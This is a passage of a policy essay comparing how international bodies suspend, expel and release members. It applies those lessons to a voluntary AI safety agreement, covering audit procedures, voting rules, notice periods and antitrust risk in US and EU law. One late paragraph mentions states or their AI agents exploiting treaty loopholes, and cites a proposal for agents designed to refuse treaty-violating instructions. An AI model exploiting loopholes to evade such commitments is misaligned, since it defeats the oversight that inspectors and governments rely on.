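| IMF | None | Removal for persistent failure to meet any obligation | Majority of Governors, with 85% of the voting power | Oral and written | Debts | 1 removal, at least 3 suspensions |
| League of Nations | 2 years | Removal for violating any covenant | All other members represented on the Council | Not specified | Obligations fell due before exit | 1 removal |
| United Nations | No clause | Removal for persistent violation of the Charter's principles | Security Council, with veto, then two-thirds of votes in the General Assembly | At the Council's discretion | Not specified | No removals |
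| WHO | No clause (1 year for the United States) | Suspension for arrears or in exceptional circumstances | World Health Assembly | Not specified | Unpaid dues | South Africa suspended in 1964 |
| Council of Europe | 3 to 15 months | Removal for serious violation of its principles | Two-thirds of votes cast and a majority of all members | Not specified | Arrears, and human rights duties for 6 months | 1 removal |
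| European Union | Up to 2 years, extendable | Suspension for serious and persistent breach | Unanimity, then a qualified majority | Before the finding of breach | Terms of any withdrawal agreement | Never completed |
| African Union | 1 year | Suspension for an unconstitutional change of government | Peace and Security Council, by consensus or two-thirds of votes | Only for a state that sits on the Council | Duties continue | About 20 suspensions, 2005–2022 |
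| ECOWAS | 1 year | Suspension for failing to meet obligations | Heads of state, normally by consensus | 30 days to reply | Duties during the notice year | At least 3 suspensions since 2020 |
| Organization of American States | 2 years | Suspension after the overthrow of a democratic government | Two-thirds of all members | Diplomacy must fail first | Duties continue | Honduras suspended in 2009 |
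| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | None | Nobody | None | Liability for earlier breaches | No power to use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Suspension for failing to correct a breach (expulsion forbidden) | All members, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Request and deadline | Duties continue | Syria suspended in 2021 |
| Kimberley Process | No clause | Removal from the list for not meeting the entry requirements | Consensus, or the Chair's notice | Not specified | Nothing | 2 removals, 1 suspension |
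| EITI | None enforced | Delisting for missing corrective actions | Board, with 13 votes and a third of each group | Statement, review and appeal | Nothing | Gabon delisted in 2013, 4 suspensions in March 2017 |
| Responsible Care (US) | Not specified | Expulsion for ignoring the codes | The trade association | Not specified | Nothing | No expulsions in the 1990s |

### How members used these powers

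Governments facing a sanction often leave before it is imposed. Greece withdrew from the Council of Europe before the vote on its suspension, Cuba left the IMF while a complaint against it was pending, and Russia gave the Council of Europe notice of withdrawal the day before it was removed. A long notice period does little to prevent this, because a government can announce its exit at once.

Many members stayed, though. Czechoslovakia waited for the IMF to remove it, and the Republic of Congo demanded to be let back into the diamond trade. Of the four countries that the EITI board suspended in March 2017, only Azerbaijan left immediately. Whether a member stayed seems to have depended mostly on what the body could still offer it. Sudan hoped for loans and Congo wanted buyers, while the Greek colonels wanted nothing that they could still get from the Council of Europe. Syria fits this pattern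 less well, since Assad's government stayed in the OPCW but gained little from it.

Suspension is far more common than removal. Together, these bodies have removed at least six members, while the African Union alone has suspended about 20 since 2005. Suspension often requires fewer votes than removal, as at the IMF, and members can reverse it. The Council of Europe suspended Russia before removing it, even though both steps required the same majority.

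Large members are hard to suspend or expel. Some hold a veto, as at the UN and the IMF, while Russia's share of the diamond supply helps to protect it in the Kimberley Process. Smaller members can also be safe if the decision must be unanimous and they have an ally, as Poland and Hungary did in the EU. The Council of Europe could remove Russia because none of its members had a veto.

Organisations do not always hold the hearings they promise. Sudan and Azerbaijan argued their cases in person before the IMF and the EITI voted, but ECOWAS never gave Niger its 30 days to reply. Sudan's unpaid debt and Azerbaijan's unfinished reforms were slow failures, which left time for a hearing. After a coup or an invasion, members have usually felt that they could not wait. The EU is the exception, because it held repeated hearings and never voted.

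A state usually still owes its debts after its membership ends, but the organisation may not be able to collect them. The IMF can turn to arbitrators, while the WHO has no similar way to collect from the United States.

### How often states leave treaties

Most of these cases are famous confrontations, and lawyers long judged exit from treaties by such cases, treating it as a rare and drastic step. In 2005 the law professor Laurence Helfer tested that view by counting exits in the records of the UN and other organisations. His *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports 1,546 denunciations and withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications.

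The exits were concentrated in a few treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a party by 2004. Older treaties were much more likely to have lost one, and 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the war had done so. The rate of exit relative to the growing total of ratifications stayed level or fell slightly.

Many of these exits did not involve a dispute. A state that ratifies a revised labour or shipping convention often leaves the old version automatically, and foreign ministries sometimes withdraw from treaties that nobody uses. Helfer also excluded treaties without an exit clause and notices that a government cancelled before they took effect, so his count omits some disputes, including Indonesia's departure from the UN in 1965. The figures show that leaving a treaty is routine, but they are a poor measure of how often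 governments have disputes.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied exit clauses in a random sample of 142 treaties from the UN's published series. According to Helfer's account of their results, 60% of the treaties had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. The usual notice period was six or twelve months.

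They also found that notice periods tended to be longer where the treaty had an enforcement problem, meaning that each party could gain by cheating while the others complied. Some treaties also forbid withdrawal for their first few years, and this initial period tended to be longer where there was a commitment problem, as when a government wants to bind itself against a later change of mind.

The main weapons treaties do not fit the finding on notice periods well. Few subjects offer a bigger reward for cheating than nuclear or chemical weapons, yet parties can leave those treaties in about three months, probably because governments refuse to stay bound for long once a neighbour starts to arm. A tendency across 142 treaties can have such exceptions, but a drafter could not safely choose a notice period based on the average.

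Most of the sampled treaties were also bilateral, so one party's exit would end the treaty. Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in multilateral treaties. Koremenos's later study of a broader sample, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), found a withdrawal clause in 70% of agreements. It found an escape clause, which lets a party set aside some duties for a time without leaving, in 19%, and some agreements had both. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. The UN Charter and the WHO's constitution, which last indefinitely and have no provision on leaving, are thus quite unusual.

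### Who leaves and who gets suspended

The best evidence on withdrawal from organisations, as opposed to treaties in general, comes from the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) explains how they searched news archives for exits and checked them against other records. Their dataset covers 198 countries and 534 organisations from 1914 to 2022, and contains 488 exits. They then used statistical tests to compare the states that left with those that stayed. Most of the figures below come from their article for the political science site Good Authority.

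| | Withdrawals | Suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 387 since 1914 | 101 since 1939, including a handful of permanent expulsions |
| More likely when | The state's policies have moved away from other members', or its power is declining | More of the organisation's members are democracies |
| Less likely when | No clear factor reported | The state has a large economy, oil, or an alliance with a regional power |
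| Members that later returned | About half | Almost 80% |

Withdrawals have run at three or four a year for a century, with no upward trend, even though the number of organisations has grown. News archives probably miss more of the early, quiet exits than the recent ones, so the real rate may have fallen. No member has ever withdrawn from 444 of the 534 organisations. Suspensions, by contrast, increased from the late 1990s to a peak in 2013 and then declined. Almost 70% of suspensions followed coups, rigged elections or other political backsliding.

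The dataset includes only bodies with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. It therefore leaves out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UN Human Rights Council and the Kimberley Process. Of the 66 bodies that the United States decided to leave in January 2026, only six qualify.

Tests give little support to two popular explanations for withdrawal. Populist and nationalist governments complain more about international organisations but do not leave them at a higher rate, and organisations with more authority do not lose more members. The evidence is less settled on contagion, in which one country's withdrawal prompts others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas earlier studied about 200 withdrawals since 1945 and found contagion to be one of the main factors, but in 2026 they described it as unusual and attributed most clusters of withdrawals to geopolitical turmoil or to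 one country leaving several bodies at once. They do find that an organisation is more likely to collapse after a founding member leaves.

They see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move. By their count, two-thirds of withdrawals aimed to negotiate a change, and about 90% of threats to withdraw were not carried out. In 2018 the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for mail between countries. It negotiated lower costs for itself and cancelled the withdrawal before the notice period ended. That period gave the other members time to make an offer and the United States time to reconsider.

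The 90% figure is hard to interpret, because a government that never carries out a threat may have won a concession or been bluffing, or an election may have intervened. The bargaining account also fits the postal dispute much better than it fits Greece in 1969 or Russia in 2022, which were trying to escape a judgement on their conduct.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also write in Good Authority that they know of no organisation that has refused a member's withdrawal. The WHO came close to doing so with the Soviet Union in 1949, as did the Organization of American States with Honduras in 2009. The claim holds better in practice than in law, because the Soviet Union stopped taking part anyway.

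States that withdraw from international organisations suffer mostly in reputation. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) links withdrawal to worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. States that leave are also less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council, and other states sign fewer treaties with them. Their material losses are limited on average, but the paper tests this only for economic organisations. The losses may also be small partly because states with good alternatives are more likely to leave. A state forced out by the others might lose much more.

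The finding that strong states avoid suspension matches the cases, though another study complicates it. Grundsfeld, in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, examines why regional organisations with overlapping memberships so often treat the same state differently. His case comparisons suggest that the difference depends more on the state's relationship with each organisation than on its relative power or the wording of the suspension clause. This is compatible with the statistics because a country has the same oil wealth in every organisation it belongs to. Oil may therefore help explain whether any organisation suspends a country, but not why one does and another does not.

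Grundsfeld's own example is less convincing about the role of rules. In 2022 the Council of Europe suspended Russia, but the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) did not. The OSCE normally decides by consensus, so the voting rule must have mattered. Grundsfeld also counts 96 suspensions by regional organisations alone between 1990 and 2022, almost as many as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find for all organisations since 1939. The two counts probably rest on different definitions of suspension.

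### The members that backed down

None of these figures can show whether the threat of suspension or removal works, because a member that gives in to the threat is not counted as an exit. Zimbabwe, for example, paid the IMF in 2006 and kept its membership, so it does not appear in a list of removals.

The distortion can be large. Suppose organisations threaten to suspend 100 violators. Seventy comply, and the organisations suspend the other 30, six of which later reform. A researcher who looks only at suspensions will find a success rate of 20%, although 76 of the 100 violators changed course. But some of the 70 might have complied without any threat, in which case 76% would overstate the effect. To estimate the effect of threats, a researcher would need to know about all of them, including those diplomats made in private, and compare the threatened violators with similar ones that nobody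 threatened.

Selection also biases the record in the other direction. Organisations rarely suspend powerful members, so there is little evidence of how such members would react. Many of the recorded cases involve coup governments, which are about the hardest for a sanction to influence.

Half is probably too low a return rate for withdrawals, because some recent leavers will come back later. The 80% return rate after suspension is good evidence that suspension seldom ends a membership permanently, but much weaker evidence that suspended governments reform. Guinea and Gabon, for example, returned to the African Union with their coup leaders still in power.

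### Expulsion in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which groups can expel members. Most use a public goods game. In a simple version, four people each receive ten tokens and secretly decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each person ends with 20 tokens. If one person keeps all ten while the others contribute everything, that person ends with 25 and the others with 15. Each player therefore does best by contributing nothing, but if all four do so, they end with ten each. When people play such games repeatedly without sanctions, they usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less over time.

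In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), groups could expel members by majority vote. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what people had, and the groups earned significantly more than comparison groups without the vote. The 2004 working paper adds that groups expelled only the lowest contributors. Contributions fell very sharply in the last period, when no further vote could follow, so many players had evidently been cooperating because of the threat. A government that has already decided to leave is in much the same position as a player in the last period.

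Timing also matters. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a 15-round game in which players voted once on expulsion, after round five. In one version, the remaining players also voted after round ten on whether to punish each other, and the prospect of that vote raised contributions in the rounds before it. This result supports keeping another sanction in reserve. In related experiments by Neuhofer and Kittel (2015) and by Solda and Villeval (2019), longer exclusions produced more cooperation.

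Groups will also choose to adopt an exclusion rule. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, Astrid Dannenberg and her co-authors let groups decide whether to have one, which was free in some sessions and costly in others. Many groups adopted it even at a cost. In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) tested the reverse threat, that a cooperative player will leave a free-rider. The chance to leave raised contributions, while the chance to choose partners at the start had little effect. An exit right can therefore support cooperation, provided the free-rider needs the person who might leave.

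However, an organisation that threatens all its members may get them to behave well but learn little about which of them it can trust. Experimenters compared contributions made under a threat of punishment with anonymous ones. The anonymous contributions were lower but predicted people's later choices better. Groups that began anonymously then contributed more in the second stage.

Students in a laboratory differ from states in ways that mostly make expulsion look better than it would be among states. They can see exactly what each person contributed, whereas Syria hid its chemical weapons for years. They have equal votes and no veto, and they cannot resign just before the vote to save face. An expelled student has no allies who might retaliate and no citizens who would lose access to a court.

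The biggest difference is in what expulsion takes away. An expelled player loses a share of the pot, which resembles losing IMF credit or access to the diamond market. Expelling a state from a weapons ban takes away little that it values and frees it to build the weapons. Companies in a trade association are somewhat closer to the students in the experiments, since there are often few of them and they know each other well. But an expelled chemical company still benefits if the industry's reputation improves, so it keeps part of the shared benefit. The experiments are good evidence that expulsion can sustain cooperation when members can observe each other and exclusion hurts, but they cannot show how often organisations meet those conditions.

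### Universality or integrity

Lawyers and diplomats were arguing about whether to remove states from organisations long before anyone counted the cases. Some put universality first and would keep violators inside, where other members can influence them, while others put integrity first and hold that membership must mean compliance. Delegates voiced both views at San Francisco in 1945, where opponents of a UN expulsion clause warned that it would release the worst offenders from their obligations. Louis Sohn published an article on expulsion and forced withdrawal in 1964, the year the WHO suspended South Africa's vote. Konstantinos Magliveras, who later criticised the procedure against Russia, published a book on exclusion from international organisations in 1999.

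The best argument for universality is that removing a state gives up the tools the other members most need to influence it. A former member has no vote to suspend and often no longer has to admit inspectors, and its citizens may lose legal protection. Zoha Siddiqui and Kelebogile Zvobgo argued in Good Authority in April 2022 that expelling Russia from the Council of Europe hurt people rather than Putin. France, Britain and the United States relied on the argument about influence when they protected South Africa from expulsion in 1974.

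Supporters of integrity answer that members often hope to influence a violator without setting a deadline for change. Russia had 26 years in the Council of Europe to become more like the other members. A violator that stays also votes on rules for everyone else and can block decisions, as Russia does in the Kimberley Process. *Inclusion and Exclusion in International Organizations* (2022) lists political recognition, a claim on the organisation's resources and influence over other states' policies among the benefits of membership. If violators keep all of these, members that accept the burden of complying may start to question why they should.

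Because those benefits are valuable, exclusion also raises a question of fairness, and on this point the statistics most weaken the integrity side's case. A rule that membership means compliance has to apply to everyone. If oil, economic power and the right allies protect a state from suspension, a state may be suspended because it is weak. The League expelled the Soviet Union but did not expel Italy, and the African Union made an exception for Chad. One reply is that uneven enforcement is better than none. That is reasonable for a coup or a massacre, but it will not persuade the governments that are suspended or expelled first.

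The data also cast doubt on the universality side's claim that sanctions drive members away. Almost 80% of suspended members return, so suspension by itself does not usually drive them out. The Sahel states are further evidence, since they left ECOWAS but stayed in the African Union. Comparing organisations that treated the same government differently is a promising way to study what provokes an exit. It is less useful for studying what restores democracy, because the organisations are all acting on one government and nobody can tell which one's treatment changed it.

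Statistics can show almost nothing about removal itself, because there have been only a handful of permanent expulsions in a century, for reasons ranging from missing exchange-rate data to the invasion of a neighbour. There is also no dataset that measures whether other members comply less when a violator stays, which is the main claim on the integrity side. The laboratory results and the comparison between Responsible Care and the forest industry's programme support that claim, but both settings are quite different from a treaty among states.

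Whether to expel a violator probably depends on what membership is for. A weapons ban exists to impose duties, so keeping a violator bound by them and open to inspection justifies a good deal of embarrassment. A scheme like the EITI mainly offers its members a good reputation, and every member that fails the standard but stays in weakens that reputation for the rest. Human rights organisations have the hardest choice, because they both vouch for governments and protect people from them.

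## Options for a voluntary AI safety agreement

A safety agreement between AI companies would give its members a good reputation, as the EITI does, and a careless member could damage that reputation. But the agreement would also let outsiders inspect something dangerous, as a weapons treaty does, and expelling the careless member could end inspections of that company.

### Four designs

The agreement could let members leave freely and provide no way to remove them. It could require auditors' findings to be published and suspend the benefits of a member that does not meet its commitments, with the option of adding further steps that end in compulsory withdrawal. It could also allow removal but rely on a separate contract or law to keep some duties in force afterwards.

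| Design | What a developer loses by leaving | Would removal free a reckless developer from scrutiny? |
|---|---|---|
| Free exit, no removal | Some goodwill | Nobody can remove it, but it can end the scrutiny by leaving |
| Published findings, suspended benefits | Its safety certificate and its vote on standards | Nobody can remove it, and it still owes audits while suspended |
| Steps ending in compulsory withdrawal | Its certificate and vote | Yes, unless a law requires audits |
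| Removal with surviving duties | Its certificate and vote, but it keeps the duties | No, as long as the contract or law lasts |

An agreement could let companies leave freely and give no one the power to remove them, which is roughly what they have now under the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord. The main advantage is that this encourages companies to join, because they can leave at any time and need not fear that rivals will use the rules against them. But the companies with most to gain from looking safe may also be the keenest to join, as happened with Responsible Care. They can then remain members without keeping their promises, as some Seoul signatories did.

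Publishing findings gives customers, insurers and governments reliable information, and a suspended company stays under audit. But the sanction works only if those outsiders act on the information. Development banks lent to Azerbaijan's gas projects even after the country had quit the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative. Drafters would also have to choose which benefits to suspend. AI companies may share warnings about new attacks or dangerous behaviour in their models, and a careless company would become more dangerous if it stopped receiving them, so taking away its certificate and vote is safer.

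Sudan's payments and the laboratory experiments suggest that a series of steps ending in compulsory withdrawal, like the IMF's, makes the earlier steps more credible. But Sudan had a reason to stay in the IMF because it still hoped for loans. A developer that thinks it can win the AI race without a certificate has no similar reason to stay in the agreement, and compulsory withdrawal would end its audits.

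The fourth design addresses this problem through a separate contract between each member company and its auditor, which could run for, say, three years whether or not the company remained a member. The contract would be hard to enforce. If the company locked the auditor out, a court might award only a small sum, because the auditor would have lost little more than its fee.

A law would be stronger than a voluntary agreement. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. A company expelled from a voluntary agreement would still have to accept these reviews. The power to stop a model would be much narrower, because the department would have to ask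 a federal judge and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The FRONTIER Act, one of several rival proposals before Congress, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A threshold like this could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

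A voluntary agreement adds less if a law already requires audits, but it can still set stricter standards than the law, and companies can start one before Congress acts. Until then, contracts that outlast membership look like the best of the four options, with published findings as the main sanction. These contracts also require the largest commitment from companies when they sign, so an agreement built on them might have fewer members.

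### Six companies and a missed audit

Suppose six developers, A to F, agree to let outside auditors examine their safety controls every three months. F misses two audits in a row and keeps postponing the third. The agreement might deal with this as follows:

1. Complaint. Any member or auditor may file a written complaint listing the audits a member has missed. Two missed audits within twelve months are a breach.
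2. Evidence. The complaint goes to a panel of three outsiders with no financial ties to any member. The accused chooses one, the other members choose one, and those two choose the third. The auditors give the panel their records, but the other members do not see the accused company's technical or commercial secrets.
3. Time to answer. The accused has 30 days to reply in writing and may ask for an oral hearing.
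4. Fact-finding. The panel may interview staff and visit offices. It publishes its findings, without trade secrets, by day 90.
5. Cure period. If the panel confirms the breach, the accused has 90 days to complete the missed audits. If it does, the case closes.
6. Vote. If it does not, the other members vote by day 210 on suspending its certificate and voting rights. If it has still not complied by day 300, they vote by day 330 on requiring it to withdraw. Both decisions need two-thirds of the members entitled to vote.
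7. Review. The accused may appeal to an outside arbitrator, who can examine the facts as well as the procedure. A suspension applies during the appeal, but a compulsory withdrawal does not.
8. Readmission. A suspension ends, without a vote, when the auditor confirms that the missed audits are complete. A company that had to withdraw may return after passing a full audit.

Missed audits are an easy ground to prove, because an audit either took place or it did not. A complaint that F's models were unsafe would be much harder to settle, and 60 days of fact-finding would probably not be enough.

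The agreement would also have to define what counts as an audit. Otherwise F could meet its obligations by hiring an undemanding auditor and showing it very little. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, warned that independent audits will remain "company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments.

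The readmission clause does not require a vote because the other members are F's competitors and might prefer F to remain without a certificate even after it has done everything they asked. Zimbabwe waited four years after paying the IMF to get its votes back, although the members deciding its case were not competing with it for customers.

### Who can block the vote

F does not vote on its own case, so five companies decide. The result changes if E is also under a complaint and they have agreed to protect each other. The table shows votes as a share of all members entitled to vote, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

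| Rule | Only F accused | E and F accused, E votes on F | E and F accused, E may not vote on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 of 5 needed, any 3 can block | 3 of 5 needed, E and any 2 others can block | 3 of 4 needed, any 2 can block |
| Two-thirds | 4 of 5 needed, any 2 can block | 4 of 5 needed, E and any 1 other can block | 3 of 4 needed, any 2 can block |
| Unanimity | 5 of 5 needed, any 1 can block | E blocks alone | 4 of 4 needed, any 1 can block |

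Under unanimity, E alone can save F, as Hungary could have saved Poland in the EU. A two-thirds rule is not much safer in a group this small, because A, B, C and D must all agree if E sides with F. Barring E from the vote reduces the requirement to three of those four. Under a simple majority, barring E changes nothing, since three of the four must agree either way.

If accused members could not vote in each other's cases, F could file a complaint against A just to take away A's vote. A member should therefore lose its vote in other cases only after the panel has confirmed a breach. Even then, if the panel found three of the six companies in breach, two of the remaining three could expel a rival. Requiring at least three votes in favour would prevent this.

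The agreement could instead let the panel's recommendation take effect unless four of the five other members reject it. The World Trade Organization has a stricter version, under which a dispute panel's report stands unless the members reject it by consensus. E could then protect F only if three more companies voted with it. But this would give the three outsiders on the panel a great deal of power over a company's reputation, and some companies might refuse to join.

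### F gives notice first

Suppose that F announces its withdrawal before the others can finish deciding its case, as Greece and Russia did at the Council of Europe. It gives notice on day 60, while the panel is still working.

| | The case ends when F gives notice | The case continues |
|---|---|---|
| No notice period | F leaves on day 60 with no finding against it | F leaves on day 60, and the panel reports on day 90 from the records it has |
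| 180 days' notice | F owes audits until day 240 but leaves with no finding against it | The panel reports on day 90, the members vote on suspension by day 210, and F leaves on day 240 |

A notice period and a rule that the case continues work much better together than separately. If the agreement has only a notice period, the auditors keep their access for six more months, but F can tell customers that it left over a disagreement about policy. The rule that the case continues gets the findings published, but F no longer has to answer the panel's questions unless there is also a notice period.

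F could still have left before any vote by giving notice on the day of the complaint, since its withdrawal would have taken effect on day 180. A notice period of 210 days would cover the vote on suspension in every case. That is between the four months that Finke proposes for states and the twelve months in the draft treaty on superintelligence.

With a longer notice period, removing a member could end its duties too early. If F gave twelve months' notice on day 60, it would remain a member until day 425, but if the others removed it on day 330, they would free it from its audits 95 days early. The agreement should therefore specify that removal never shortens the duties of a member that has already given notice.

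F might turn the auditors away on day 61. A voluntary agreement cannot prevent that, and the panel could only add the refusal to its findings. This is another reason to put the audits in a separate contract, perhaps with a deposit that F would lose if it refused the audits.

### Slowing down together

American competition law limits what the six companies may agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements between competitors to produce less, as illegal in themselves ("per se"). They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

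Companies that agree only to undergo audits can still develop models as fast as they like. A pacing agreement, in which they promise each other to slow down, is much riskier legally. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat it as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would probably fail if the court saw nothing in the agreement beyond that restriction. A promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court.

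In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society claimed that cheap engineering would be dangerous. A competition expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He would protect them as ancillary restraints, which are limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. This argument is persuasive for projects like shared testing, where members might have to hold back a model until the tests are complete. It is harder to apply to a cap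 on computing power that isn't part of any joint project.

### Expulsion as a boycott

Expelling F could be illegal even if the audits are lawful, because competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a company may be engaging in a group boycott. Two Supreme Court cases show when a hearing would help.

The first case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Harold Silver, a Dallas broker who did not belong to the Exchange, relied on private telephone lines to its members for prices and trades. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to cut the lines. Silver repeatedly asked why, and the Exchange replied that its policy was not to give a reason. According to Silver, one of his two firms soon stopped operating.

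The Court held that cutting the lines would normally have been illegal per se. The Exchange had a possible defence because it was supposed to regulate its members under a 1934 federal law. But that law could not justify harming a firm without telling it the charges and letting it reply, so the Exchange lost. The Court did not need to decide whether the Exchange's reasons were good.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office-supply retailer without explanation, notice or a hearing. The retailer could still buy at the same price as members, but it lost its share of the cooperative's profits, so its supplies in effect cost more. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not settle the matter, because a hearing would not make a per se illegal expulsion legal, and the lack of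 one would not make any other expulsion illegal per se.

The rule of reason applied because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something that competitors needed.

A hearing is therefore decisive when a group's defence is that a law gives it the job of policing an industry. No law gives AI companies that job, so F's case would probably depend on what it had lost. Losing a certificate that few customers ask for would be like the retailer losing its share of the profits, while losing access to advanced chips would be more like Silver losing its telephone lines. The sanctions most likely to deter a reckless company are therefore also the most likely to be illegal. For example, Nvidia signed the White House Accord, and the signatories would take a serious legal risk if they agreed that Nvidia would stop supplying an expelled developer.

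Leaving the decision to an independent panel would not remove the risk. In *Silver*, the members of the Exchange had promised in advance to obey its orders, and the Court held that their action was still collective.

The six companies should hold a hearing anyway. The hearing would give them a record showing that F had missed its audits, which would help if F claimed that they had expelled it for being a strong competitor. If Congress gave a body such as the planned SAFA a legal role in policing the industry, *Silver* would make a fair procedure essential. The Court did not decide how it would treat a body whose disciplinary decisions a federal agency can review, as the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews FINRA's.

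### The waiver debate and a lawsuit

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between companies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

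Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any company with a concern. His department was considering new guidance. One model for it is a 2014 statement that companies may generally share technical information about cyber threats, though this does not cover agreements on the pace of development.

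Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

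Guidance leaves one large gap because it only describes how the agencies will use their own powers, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Four subscribers to AI services did so on 18 September, in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of agreeing to slow down and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

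The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

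The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. But OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which gives the plaintiffs more to investigate. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

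The lawsuit strengthens the argument for an exemption, since only Congress can protect companies from such private claims. But a waiver limited to safety conversations might not cover a vote to expel F. An exemption broad enough to cover that vote would give the leading companies the power that Ferguson and Gomez fear, so it would need outside review of every expulsion.

### European law

EU law is more explicit about pacing. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It allows an exception for agreements that bring enough benefit to consumers, provided that the restrictions are indispensable and leave real competition. Companies could use this written test to defend an agreement, but they would have to prove that they met it.

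According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. An AI agreement should therefore set minimum safety standards and leave every member free to exceed them.

### If the members are states

Governments do not break the Sherman Act by making a treaty with each other. They can also solve the companies' antitrust problem by ordering them to slow down, because a company that follows such an order is obeying the law and needs no pact with its rivals. If the agreement is a binding treaty, the Vienna Convention fills the gaps in its exit terms, and a state that leaves early breaks international law.

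Inspection becomes more difficult when a treaty covers how states use AI. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that checking a state's use could reveal sensitive information, and that states or their AI agents might exploit loopholes. It proposes that governments use agents designed to refuse any instruction that would violate a particular treaty. This might keep a state to its promises between inspections. But a government that left the treaty could presumably replace those agents with ones without that limit, so the proposal would help less with a state that wanted to leave.

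The voting rules would have to change as well. The United States and China would probably not accept having only one vote each out of six, or a procedure that could remove them. If each had a veto, members could discipline only the smaller members.

Expelling a state would be a worse sanction than expelling a company, because it would release every developer on the state's territory from the treaty at once. An expelled company would still have to obey its own country's laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows suspension but forbids expulsion, offers a better model.
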